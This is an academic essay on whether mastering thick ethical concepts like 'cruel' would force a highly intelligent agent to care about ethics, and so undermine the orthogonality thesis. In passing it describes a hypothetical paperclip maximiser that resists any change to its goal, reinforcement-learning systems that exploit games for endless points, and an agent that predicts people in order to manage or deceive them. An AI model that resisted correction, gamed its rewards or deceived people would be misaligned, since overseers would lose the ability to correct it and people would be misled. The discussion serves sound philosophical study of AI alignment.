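# Do thick ethical concepts undermine the independence of intelligence and goals?

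## What the independence claim says and what thick concepts are

The orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence is, roughly, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. A very capable agent might want almost anything, including things that people would find pointless or horrible. Thick ethical concepts, such as cruel, courageous and rude, both describe and evaluate a person or an act. Some moral philosophers take them as evidence that facts and values cannot be separated as cleanly as people often assume.

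The independence claim and thick concepts have mostly separate literatures, but thick concepts raise a worry about the claim. If understanding cruelty involves caring about it, then an agent intelligent enough to understand cruelty could not be indifferent to it, and some combinations of high intelligence and strange goals would be impossible.

### The orthogonality thesis

Later writers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which treats how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, then, an agent could have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it was. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and motivation along the other, every point would represent a logically possible agent.

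A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) contrasts final goals with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve a final one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is highly intelligent in this sense if it is good at achieving its goals, whether or not they are worth achieving.

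The usual example is the paperclip maximiser. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It can do all this without hating anyone or making a mistake in its reasoning. Miller and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a person who has one chance to talk such a machine out of turning them into paperclips. If the machine were acting on a mathematical error, the person could point it out. Otherwise, the only plea that could matter is that sparing them will eventually lead to more paperclips.

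Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that intelligence and goals can be independent, starting from a case where the motive is familiar. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would not find it especially hard to work out how to make a great many, and they would not forget to eat or neglect useful science in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid would face the same questions about how many paperclips each plan would yield, and could answer them just as well.

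Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* lists what anyone who denies the thesis must accept. There would have to be some goal such that a rich, highly motivated society with a million years to spend could not design an efficient agent to pursue it, and no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. They are easier to accept for an opponent who thinks that combining high intelligence with such a goal is incoherent, since no amount of time or money would let anyone build a round square. The argument from thick concepts is meant to show an incoherence of this kind.

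Both men allow exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a self-modifying agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a restricted form that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, for example by taking it twenty years to check each time what its goal is. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that, strictly speaking, such qualifications defeat the thesis as Bostrom words it. That seems right about the wording, but the exceptions so far give little support to the hope that intelligence brings decency, because none of them rules out a goal like making paperclips, which is simple and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

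### Three versions of the thesis

People have meant different things by the thesis, and an argument may damage one version and leave the others standing.

The possibility version is the claim that such agents can exist. Bostrom states this version, and he adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. If even one paperclip maximiser is possible, however odd its design, then intelligence does not guarantee concern for people. To refute the possibility version on this point, a critic has to show that no highly intelligent agent could lack that concern.

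On the likelihood version, people are reasonably likely to build agents that combine high intelligence with strange or harmful goals. This does not follow from the possibility version, because a design can be possible without any engineer ever coming close to building it, and most engineers would prefer not to build such an agent. Armstrong concedes that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could actually build, though he thinks they make it more probable. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung takes an objection from the philosopher Peter Railton that bears on this version. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other, so that a system that acquires general intelligence would by default acquire moral abilities too. Dung notes that the thesis in Bostrom's wording would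 survive even if Railton were right. But much of the alarm that people draw from the thesis would then be unwarranted.

Arbital's strong version is that having a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, or, in the entry's phrase, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only through a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that the same blind spot made it a worse scientist. Paperclip maximisers would still be possible, but keeping their goal would make them less intelligent, so the strong version would be false.

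Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for a different contrast, so their argument can look like a refutation of the independence claim. Their strong thesis is that a given level of intelligence and a given goal are compatible in any environment, and their weak thesis is that the two are compatible in some environment. They describe an AI among powerful rivals that rewrites its final goal so that others will believe its promises. How it rewrites the goal depends on its intelligence, so their strong thesis fails. They do not dispute that an AI could have paperclips as its goal, and they expect an AI far more powerful than everything around it to keep its original goal.

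### Hume, and a choice of thinner words

Armstrong compares the thesis with David Hume's view, from 1739, that reason and morality are independent. The two are connected through Hume's account of motivation. Hume thought that no belief, even one about what would be good to do, can move anyone to act without a desire. If he is right, an agent could keep acquiring true beliefs forever without getting a new final goal from them.

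Bostrom welcomes the support, but his thesis does not depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. He adds that a very intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

Armstrong also says that his claim is narrower than Hume's, because it uses the "normatively thinner" notions of intelligence and final goals in place of reason and morality. Bostrom had made the same choice, and he illustrated it with an example from Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational.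 Bostrom takes no position on that, because his thesis is only about planning, and the man could still plan superbly. Arbital argues more bluntly that an agent able to build structures that enclose a star and capture its energy is just as powerful whether or not it fits a definition of "intelligent".

So it does little good for a critic to point out that words like "wise" or "reasonable" express approval, because defenders of the thesis have already given up those words. The critic needs to find an evaluation that an agent cannot avoid making even if it only wants to predict and plan well. Thick concepts are a promising place to look, because people constantly use them to describe and explain one another.

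### Thick and thin concepts

Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate with little or no description. If we hear that somebody did a bad thing, we learn almost nothing about what happened, but we learn more if we hear that she did a selfish thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* observes that not just any bad act can count as selfish, since the agent must have given herself some priority over other people.

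The example philosophers use most often is "cruel". If a parent asks what a child's teacher is like and someone answers that he is very cruel, the speaker has criticised him both as a teacher and as a man, without needing to add that he is not a good man. Yet a historian may also use the word to report and explain, writing that a certain king was exceptionally cruel or that the cruelties of a regime provoked rebellions. Both cases come from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). "Courageous" works in a similar way as a term of praise. Somebody who thought it meant only "not afraid to risk life and limb" would miss the distinction Socrates kept drawing between courage and rashness. To call conduct "rude" is to criticise it as conduct of a recognisable kind, such as giving offence by showing a lack of respect.

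The label "thick" for such concepts comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). By Williams's test, a thick concept is both world-guided and action-guiding. It is world-guided because people who have mastered it can apply it rightly or wrongly, and can agree on whether it fits a new case. It is action-guiding because, if it applies, this "often provides someone with a reason for action". *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* illustrates the test with infidelity. To accuse a man of infidelity is to evaluate what he did, and so to offer reasons for doing certain things. But the accuser must withdraw the charge if the man never broke an agreement.

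Both halves of the test, being world-guided and guiding action, are open to question. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, doubts that being world-guided marks a sharp boundary, because ideas that moral theorists use freely, such as consent or a right to privacy, also have plenty of factual content. He also sees a tension in Williams's position. If people can tell where a thick concept applies only by taking up its evaluative point of view, then the world alone does not guide them. Elijah Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, remarks that every useful concept guides action in some way. There are still clear cases, such as "cruel", and we can ask what follows from understanding them without drawing an exact boundary.

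In the second half, though, Williams says only that the concept often gives someone a reason for action. He does not say that everyone who understands the concept feels motivated to act. He also thought thick concepts refute only "the simplest oppositions of fact and value", and he defended a deep difference between ethics and science in the same chapter.

### The argument from understanding cruelty to caring about it

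With these pieces in place, the worry about the orthogonality thesis becomes an argument in four steps:

1. A very intelligent agent must command human concepts, cruelty included.
2. Commanding those concepts requires grasping their evaluative point.
3. Grasping that point involves being moved by it.
4. So a very intelligent agent cannot be indifferent to cruelty.

No single paper appears to state all of this. It is a reconstruction from claims that different people have defended for different purposes, and some of them would be surprised to see their claims combined with the others'.

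Even defenders of the orthogonality thesis support the first step. Bostrom counts social skills among the things at which a superintelligence would beat every human, and adds that it could think better than people about morality, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. Armstrong expects even a human-level AI to debate the proper role of religion in politics as well as an average person, and a superhuman one to motivate employees better than any manager. It is hard to see how a machine could do that without knowing what its employees would call cruel. There are two objections to this step. First, an agent that never had to deal with human beings might never need their concepts, which would be enough to save the possibility version of the thesis. Second, an agent might perfectly predict what people call cruel without possessing the concept as they do. Arbital describes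 a paperclip maximiser like this and holds that any further "understanding" it lacks makes no difference to its powers.

Williams, Putnam and John McDowell all defend something like the second step. McDowell argued that an outsider to a community's values could not work out where its members would apply such a word. Williams thinks an observer can learn to anticipate how a community uses a concept without sharing its values, so long as he enters imaginatively into the concept's point. Putnam holds, more strongly, that a person who had never shared the relevant ethical outlook could not acquire the concept at all, and that using it with skill afterwards takes a continuing ability to identify with that outlook, at least in imagination. The difference matters a great deal here because people can imagine an outlook without holding it, as novelists, spies and confidence tricksters do. If Putnam's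 stronger condition is true, an agent that has mastered "cruel" must have cared about cruelty at some point, though not necessarily now.

Millgram thinks Williams never supplied an argument here, only a suggestion that one might exist. Even if people need a certain evaluative outlook to notice certain facts, he says, it does not follow that the facts and the values are one thing. People also need livers to notice facts, and no one concludes from this that facts and livers are hard to tell apart.

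The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support among admirers of thick concepts. Its natural defenders are judgement internalists, who hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily moved, to some degree, not to do it. Putnam rejects the step because he thinks someone may know that something is cruel, or even evil, and not be moved to refrain. He borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's explanation that boredom, weakness, apathy and despair can all leave people without the desires that would fit their own value judgements. Putnam is also one of the best-known defenders of the second step, so anyone defending the whole argument has to find support for the third elsewhere.

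The closest published relatives of the argument do not use thick concepts. Dung reports one from Olle Häggström, who holds that three metaethical views together entail that a superintelligence would be moral: that there are objective moral truths, that they are knowable, and that judging something to be one's duty necessarily motivates. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* argues along similar lines that a mind millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its pursuits to match. Both arguments require objective moral truth, which is a strong assumption. The main attraction of the argument from thick concepts is that it assumes less here, since people of many philosophical persuasions agree that some acts are cruel. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a study of how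 people perceive AI agents, found that people infer moral competence and even moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. Because people already tend to draw this conclusion, the argument may seem plausible to them whether or not its steps support it.

If the steps held, the conclusion would refute the possibility version, because it is stated with "cannot". If step 3 were weakened to the claim that grasping the point of "cruel" usually brings some motivation, the argument would threaten only the likelihood version. If an agent could understand cruelty and stay unmoved, but only through some contrivance that reduced its intelligence, that would refute the strong version but not the possibility version.

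In every case the motive might be weak. An agent that slightly disliked cruelty but wanted paperclips much more would still make paperclips, which is Bostrom's point about overriding desires. Cruelty is also only one kind of wrong. Putnam points out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. A machine that killed everyone quickly and painlessly for their atoms might not count as cruel either. A defender of the argument would have to repeat it for "callous", "unjust", "ruthless" and many other concepts before it described an agent that anyone could trust.

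### Two further routes

Someone who doubts these claims about concepts may still suspect that intelligence and goals are connected. One reason is that an agent's beliefs and goals may not be separable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation unrealistic and traces it to classical decision theory, which describes an agent with one set of variables for what it knows and an independent set for what it prefers. The paper argues that in living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish. Evolved intelligence is in that sense "inherently value-laden". A related position, the obliqueness thesis, is that goals are neither fully independent of intelligence nor determined by it.

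The observation about organisms is plausible, but it concerns how values shape learning, and a critic of the orthogonality thesis needs to show that intelligence limits which values an agent can have. A creature whose curiosity helps it find food has value-laden intelligence, and so would a machine whose curiosity helped it make paperclips. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, but thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

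According to Dung, a successful objection would have to show that having or learning some problem-solving ability requires a particular final goal. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much of a specified reward as it can, provides some evidence against such a requirement. Engineers can train systems to excel at almost any reward they choose, and systems trained on video games have found exploits that let them score points indefinitely by moving in circles, a highly skilled but pointless behaviour. Dung leaves open whether training on nearly any reward could also produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. If it could not, the range of possible goals would be narrower, but nothing yet shows that the remaining goals would tend to be kind.

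The other route starts from moral disagreement. Many moral disputes depend partly on facts. Two people who argue about the death penalty may disagree about whether it deters murder, and good enough evidence might change one person's mind. Suppose most moral disputes are like this, and there is little radical disagreement, meaning disagreement that would persist even if both sides knew all the facts and reasoned well. Then we might expect an agent that knew far more than any human to reach the moral views that well-informed humans would agree on.

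Williams gives reasons to doubt the supposition. He compares ethical judgements with judgements of colour. A scientific account of colour vision explains why observers see as they do, and it also vindicates them by showing how their eyes give them reliable knowledge of the physical world. An account of why a society uses its thick concepts would show how its members find their way around their social world, but not whether their way of life is a good one compared with others, which is itself an ethical question. Williams saw no hope that the truth of ethical claims would lead investigators to converge on them. He thought that facts about human nature would also leave many ways of life open.

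Field studies and surveys can help show whether people in fact disagree so deeply, but they cannot settle the argument alone. People who come to agree once they have the facts may do so because they already wanted similar things. They dislike pain, love their children and resent being cheated. A paperclip maximiser could know all the same facts without having any of those wants.

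## Can the description in a word like cruel be separated from the evaluation?

The second step of the argument from cruelty to caring is that nobody can master a concept like "cruel" without grasping its evaluative point. This step is false if "cruel" is an ordinary description with disapproval added. In that case, an agent could learn the description, use it to predict what people will call cruel, and ignore the disapproval. A machine's mastery of human concepts would not be evidence about its values.

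Philosophers who accept separability think that a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part that can in principle be separated. Their opponents think that "cruel" expresses a single evaluative idea with no neutral descriptive part. An early dispute over this question was about bad manners.

### Foot on rudeness

In 1958 the philosopher Philippa Foot tried to derive an evaluation from a plain fact. Many philosophers follow Hume in believing that purely descriptive premises never entail an evaluative conclusion, a view known as the "is-ought gap". Foot thought "rude" was a counterexample. If a guest's remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, she held, it would be inconsistent to accept that description and deny that the remark was rude. Yet to call a remark rude is to condemn it. So a fact about offence and respect seems to entail a condemnation for any reasoner,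 including a machine that had only kept a record of who offended whom.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher and one of Foot's main targets, replied that this pattern of inference proves too much. His example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, was an ethnic slur. If Foot's inference is sound, then "is a native of Germany" should entail "is a kraut". But "kraut" is a term of contempt, so anyone who learned where a man was born would have to despise him, as a matter of logic. Slurs may not evaluate in the same way as "rude", so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the reply with "lewd", a thick word that many people avoid because they reject the sexual morality behind it:

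1. The act is an overt sexual display.
2. So it is lewd.
3. So it is bad in a certain way.

If each line entails the next, the first entails the third, so everyone who notices that a carnival dancer is putting on an overt sexual display must think it bad. But people plainly can notice the display without condemning it. At most, they have to grant that the dance is lewd in some neutral sense, which they could signal with scare quotes or a certain tone of voice. By the same reasoning, someone could grant that the guest's remark was "rude" in a neutral sense without objecting to it.

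This does not quite refute Foot. A person who refuses to say "lewd" has not shown that the dance isn't lewd. Foot compared such a person to someone who admits something about dried plums but won't say it about prunes, even though they are the same thing. Hare's better answer is that speakers express condemnation by choosing a word like "rude", and that someone can believe the fact the word reports without condemning anything. If that is right, a machine could know everything that makes a remark rude without having to disapprove of it.

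### McDowell's outsider

Hare's answer assumes that a neutral equivalent of "rude" is possible, even if English has no word for it. McDowell attacked this assumption in 1981. He imagined a close-knit moral community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider trying to work out which actions its members will count as examples. The outsider does not share their admiration for these actions and makes no attempt to understand it. McDowell doubted that he could succeed. The argument runs:

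1. If someone could split an evaluative concept into an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things, then an outsider could learn which things the concept applies to without understanding its evaluative point.
2. No outsider could learn this.
3. So nobody can split the concept in this way.

The first premise is that a neutral description would give the outsider something to look out for. He could learn "chaste" by noticing what the examples have in common, as a birdwatcher learns to identify a song. The second premise is McDowell's claim that an outsider who had memorised everything the community has called chaste so far would still not know how to apply the word to new cases. This is a thought experiment, but language models now provide a rough real version of it, since they learn from human text without a human upbringing.

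In *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, Blomberg (2007) says the intuition that people must share the evaluation in a word like "kind" to predict how others will apply it is contestable. Hare contested it by describing a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. Hare saw no difficulty in this person predicting that others would also call a newcomer with very similar qualities kind.

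Blomberg thinks Hare missed the point by assuming that the newcomer resembles other kind people in some neutral respect, which is what McDowell doubts. Blomberg also puts the burden of proof on Hare, who has to defend the claim that every thick concept has a neutral equivalent, while McDowell needs only one that has none. That seems fair for their dispute, but using McDowell's argument against the orthogonality thesis requires more than one such concept. "Cruel", "callous", "unjust" and the others that matter for how an agent treats people must all lack neutral equivalents.

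Millgram generalizes Hare's use of scare quotes into a recipe for giving any thick concept a "starred" partner, which applies to the same things without the evaluation. One objection is that nobody could learn starred "cruel" without first learning "cruel". Millgram replies that a concept's origin doesn't determine what it takes to master it. Programmers got "debugging" from a word for insects, but a novice can learn to debug without thinking about insects. "Hat-rack" is different, since it is hard to see how anyone could understand it without knowing what a hat is. Assuming that starred "cruel" is like "hat-rack" would beg the question. Millgram admits that the recipe looks suspicious, but thinks it is up to Williams, who took over McDowell's argument, to explain what is wrong with it.

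### Shapelessness

Later writers call McDowell's explanation of why the outsider would fail "shapelessness". *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) describes the shape of a concept as what all the things that fall under it have in common. A thick concept is shapeless if this common feature is evaluative, so that nobody can state it in neutral terms. In Roberts's example, it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, but it can also be tactful to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting people is impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves a speaker from a blunder. A neutral description of who moved and who spoke might not include any feature that these acts share and tactless acts lack.

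If "cruel" is shapeless, cruel acts have no pattern in common that could be described in neutral terms. This is a stronger claim than that English lacks a neutral word for those acts, since someone could coin one. It is also stronger than the claim that the neutral description is no part of what "cruel" means. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned just by understanding the word "water". Shapelessness would rule out a neutral pattern in cruel acts even if it had to be discovered in this way.

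This is compatible with the common view that moral differences depend on other differences, so that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral way. McDowell accepts this view, but points out that it guarantees only a neutral difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't cruel, not a neutral feature that all cruel acts share. Someone could list every cruel act in neutral terms and still be unable to say, in those terms, why they belong on the same list.

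The evidence for shapelessness is weak. Roberts says that there is no knockdown argument for it or against it. Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but Hare thinks the outsider would succeed, so he sees no failure to explain. People do struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without using "cruel" or a similar word. Millgram answers that most words resist definition, whether or not they evaluate, because people usually coin a new word only when existing ones don't express what they mean. "Chair" is also hard to define, but no one concludes from this that being a chair is partly a matter of value.

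"Cruel" may not be a good example of a shapeless concept. Simon Blackburn, a philosopher who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, grants that some concepts are shapeless, and according to Blomberg his examples are "funny", "gross" and "divine". But he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a descriptive shape. One practical reason to expect this is that a concept with a shape is easier to teach, and children seem to learn "cruel" from a modest number of examples.

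Even a shapeless concept might be learnable from neutral information. Blomberg mentions a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, who defends irreducibly thick concepts, that neural networks show how a creature made of ordinary matter could master one. A network can learn from examples without finding a simple feature they all share. If a network learned "cruel" this way, McDowell's defenders could say that it must have grasped the evaluative point. They might be right, but grasping the evaluative point would then sound like a skill at sorting cases, which a paperclip maximiser could have as well as anyone.

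### Putnam's entanglement and Millgram's doubts

Putnam made the broader claim that fact and value are entangled in the language people use about one another. Millgram quotes Putnam's example of a man called John who is very inconsiderate, thinks about nobody but himself and would do practically anything for money. Each of these may be a simple description, but after hearing all three we hardly need to be told that John is not a very good person. Putnam thought that facts and values look independent only when people state the facts in the jargon of physics or bureaucracy and the values in the most abstract words.

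Millgram replies that we can still separate the description in "inconsiderate" from the evaluation. Putnam himself noticed that a speaker can use such a word to predict and explain what someone will do without meaning to blame them. A company that wanted to know which customers would shout at its staff might use the word this way.

Putnam also appealed to politics, saying that he had never heard an argument about schools, unemployment or drugs in which the two sides agreed on the facts and differed only about values. Millgram suspects that the disagreements about facts come from ordinary self-deception, since people are careless with the facts when evidence is hard to find and they have a large stake in the answer. If they thought that the facts depended on each person's values, they would have little reason to argue about them.

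Putnam imagines a society of "super-Benthamites", whose values differ so much from ours that they describe human situations with different concepts. None of their statements need be false, but Putnam says that we could not accept their whole description of the human world as adequate. Millgram thinks this shows only that people's values select which facts they attend to. Putnam's further claim, that the facts themselves depend on values, relies on his theory that truth is an idealised form of rational acceptability, and someone who rejects that theory can reject the claim. Values may well select which facts machines attend to as well. A paperclip maximiser would ignore much that people find important, but where its plans depended on people, it would have a reason to attend to what they attend to.

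Millgram's dilemma underlies these replies. It applies to anyone who says that using a thick concept requires a shared outlook. If the outlook helps determine what the concept applies to, then the concept combines a descriptive test and an evaluative one, which can be told apart. For example, people might call an act courageous only if it shows a lack of fear in danger and they also approve of it. If the outlook makes no difference to what the concept applies to, then people need it only as a motive for learning the concept, as one might need to love stamps to put up with the jargon of stamp collecting. Neither case threatens the distinction between fact and value.

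McDowell also argued that if "courageous" were a description plus a rule about what to do when the description fits, someone who followed the rule would act just as a courageous person would. But no rule that we could write down, he argued, would always give the right answer. Millgram offers the concept of a winner as a counterexample. A judge who sees that a runner came first has a reason to give her the prize, though he may prudently hold back if the mafia has decided that someone else is to win. A description and a rule with exceptions can reproduce this concept, because applying it doesn't determine what the judge will do. McDowell's argument works only for concepts that guarantee that whoever applies them acts rightly, and Millgram sees no reason to believe that anyone has ever mastered such a concept.

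Millgram rejects the fact-value distinction, but on grounds other than thick concepts. He complains that Williams never supplied the argument from thick concepts. He followed the citations back through Putnam and McDowell to the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, and reports that none of them made the argument either.

### Analyses with an evaluation inside

Defenders of separability can agree, against Hare, that the outsider would fail, and instead deny McDowell's first premise. They can do this by offering an analysis in which description and evaluation are distinct parts of the word's meaning, but the descriptive part does not determine what the word applies to.

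Stephan Burton proposed an analysis of such words in 1992. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an act is courageous if it is good, at least in one respect, because of some particular instance of sticking to one's guns at great personal risk. Other instances may not be good, depending on the details and the context, and the meaning of "courageous" does not list the details that matter. An outsider could therefore learn to spot people sticking to their guns and still not know which of them were courageous. Burton's critics ask how anyone picks out the right instances, since the analysis is circular if that takes a prior understanding of courage.

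In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) offer two patterns of analysis that leave less to the particular case. In the first, the description specifies a general type of property, and the evaluation determines which properties of that type count. On this analysis, to call a distribution of goods just is to say that it is good and that it has certain distributive properties that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of the word does not specify which properties these are. An egalitarian thinks that equal shares make a distribution good, while a rival thinks that shares in proportion to merit do. They can disagree about one concept because they share the analysis but specify different properties. But someone who called a kind act towards a stranger "distributively just" would be misusing the term, since the act isn't a distribution.

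Dancy objects that he doesn't understand how a word could have too little descriptive meaning to determine what it applies to. He says any descriptive meaning could stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree, but say it would be a different concept from the thick one. For example, the descriptive part of "distributively just", taken alone, applies to every distribution, just or unjust.

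Their second pattern puts another evaluation inside the description, and they use it for virtues and vices. An act is courageous, roughly, if:

- it is good;
- the agent accepts harm, or a risk of it, to achieve goods that outweigh the harm;
- and this feature makes any act that has it good.

The second condition mentions goods, so nobody can apply it without some view about which goals are good. Elstein and Hurka contrast the Spartans who died at Thermopylae to protect Greek civilisation with a man who refuses a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life". Both risk death, but only the Spartans do it for something worth the risk, so they are courageous and he is foolhardy. People who disagree about what is worth a risk will also disagree about courage. Suppose a woman sacrifices her career for a protest she knows will change nothing. Those who think symbolic acts are valuable in themselves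 may call her courageous, and those who don't will call her foolhardy.

Under either pattern the outsider fails, as McDowell said, but the concept still consists of neutral description and thin evaluation. Roberts, who aims to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducible, accepts that McDowell's argument defeats only analyses in which the neutral part alone determines what the word applies to. Roberts concludes that a defender of inseparability must therefore also hold that thick concepts are shapeless, that there are no useful general principles for what makes an act tactful, and that calling an act tactful evaluates it without calling it good in any respect.

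Elstein and Hurka consider an opponent who accepts their analyses but thinks that we must learn what counts as a good goal separately for each virtue. On this view, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for, as courage requires, and still have to find out whether it was worth sticking to in the face of distractions, as integrity requires. That is hard to believe. More plausibly, the two virtues involve the same idea of a good goal.

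### Väyrynen on meaning and use

All these analyses put the evaluation somewhere in the meaning of the word. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen argued in 2013 that it lies instead in how people use the word. This looks wrong at first, because it sounds very odd to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel and not bad in any way. The simplest explanation for the oddness is that the sentence contradicts itself.

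The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the evidence on the other side, much of it about the word "chaste". People who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" or "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". The last three sentences don't assert that she is chaste, so if praise were simply part of what "chaste" asserts, it should disappear in them, but it doesn't. Speakers can also set the evaluation aside. They can say that whether or not Isolde is chaste, she is in no way good for her restraint, or complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hope for better next year. Many speakers find nothing wrong with such sentences, and researchers have since tested how far people will let a speaker take an evaluation back.

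Väyrynen explains all this by treating the evaluation as background. A critic who calls a show lewd is mainly saying that it is a certain kind of show. The critic takes for granted that such shows are bad, and listeners pick this up because they know that most people who use the word think so. This explains the reluctance to ask whether Isolde is chaste, since even asking would suggest that the speaker shared the background evaluation.

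Defenders of the older view can reply that someone who thinks restraint is never good, and that "chaste" means good because of one's restraint, must conclude that nobody is chaste. That would explain why he avoids a question that assumes Isolde might be chaste. They can also ask whether Väyrynen's tests prove too much. If people could come to object to "good" and "bad" as they object to "chaste", the same tests might show that evaluation is not part of the meaning of thin words either. The linguistic evidence leaves the matter open, and because it concerns words, it would not settle what having the concept requires.

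### A trial definition of cruel

A neutral definition of "cruel" might be "inflicting great pain on someone". This is too broad, because it includes Putnam's example of a surgeon operating before anaesthesia, who caused great pain without being cruel. It is also too narrow. If a son looking after his bedridden father left him cold, thirsty and frightened for two days because he couldn't be bothered to go upstairs, most people would call this cruel, even though he inflicted nothing in the ordinary sense.

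Both cases suggest that the agent's attitude matters. Elstein and Hurka point out that the Oxford English Dictionary defines cruelty by delight in another's pain or indifference to it. So a second definition might be that a cruel act causes great pain, or lets it go on, because the agent either wants the pain for its own sake or is indifferent to it. The surgeon no longer counts as cruel, since he wants to save the patient and regrets the pain. The son does count as cruel, because he is indifferent. The definition still seems neutral, since pain, desire and indifference are all matters of psychology.

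A harsh coach is a harder case for the second definition. He makes a girl of fourteen run until she vomits and humiliates her in front of the team when she slows down. He doesn't enjoy this, and he isn't indifferent to it. It bothers him a little to see her cry, but he thinks it is worth it if she wins a school race. By that definition he is not cruel, but many people would say that he is. Fewer would call him cruel if she were training to escape from a war zone on foot. The judgment seems to depend on whether he cares too little about her suffering, given how bad it is and how much she stands to gain, and "too little" is an evaluation.

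Putnam raises a second problem. Corrupting a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent could be extremely cruel, even if she never feels any pain. We could add wasted talent to the definition, then humiliation, lost trust and so on, but we would choose what to add by asking what is bad for people.

Elstein and Hurka deal with the case of the wasted talent by replacing "pain" with "evil", meaning anything bad for the victim. They do not discuss a coach, but they analyse nepotism as caring more about one's own children, compared with strangers, than is appropriate, and the same idea works here. An act is cruel, roughly, if:

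- it is bad;
- the agent causes some evil to another, or lets it continue, either wanting that evil for its own sake or caring about it much less than its badness calls for;
- and this feature makes any act that has it bad.

This gives the right answer about the surgeon, the son, the coach and the corrupter. It also explains arguments about coaches as disagreements about how bad humiliation is and how much a race matters. But it is no longer neutral, because besides the overall verdict that the act is bad, it contains two further evaluations, of what is an evil and of how much concern that evil calls for.

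Defining "cruel" by what people think might make the description neutral again, but it would not capture what the word means. On this definition, a cruel act is one that causes something the speaker's community considers bad, with less concern than the community considers due. A good enough survey could establish these opinions. But the first person in a town to say that bear-baiting was cruel was not mistaken about his neighbours' opinions; he thought they were wrong. The definition might still work very well for predicting what the neighbours will call cruel. Elstein and Hurka distinguish knowing what a community means to apply a thick word to, which requires knowing which evaluations its members make, from knowing what the word really applies to, which requires knowing which evaluations are correct.

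### What follows for the orthogonality thesis

An agent that wants to manage or deceive people mostly needs to predict them, and for that it mostly needs to know which evaluations they make. If Hare or Blackburn is right about "cruel", it may not need even that, because a neutral pattern would be enough for prediction. The second step of the argument would then fail, and the argument would not undermine any of the three versions of the thesis.

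On Elstein and Hurka's account, an agent that understands "cruel" must also understand judgements about good and bad, which partly supports the second step. But the evaluations inside the concept are thin ones, so the remaining question is whether an agent could understand "bad" and not care. The same is true of Burton's analysis. Philosophers were debating that question long before they discussed thick concepts. If Väyrynen is right, an agent needs to know only that people who say "cruel" generally disapprove of what they are describing, which is a fact about speakers that an indifferent observer could record.

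Inseparability would help the critic most. If no neutral description picks out everything that is cruel, and the meaning of "cruel" doesn't contain a thin evaluation such as "bad", then an agent that applies the word correctly to new cases must understand a distinctive evaluation. This might even count somewhat against the strong version of the thesis. A kind agent could consult its own reactions to tell what people will find cruel, while a paperclip maximiser would have to work out reactions it didn't have, so its strange goal would create a small extra difficulty.

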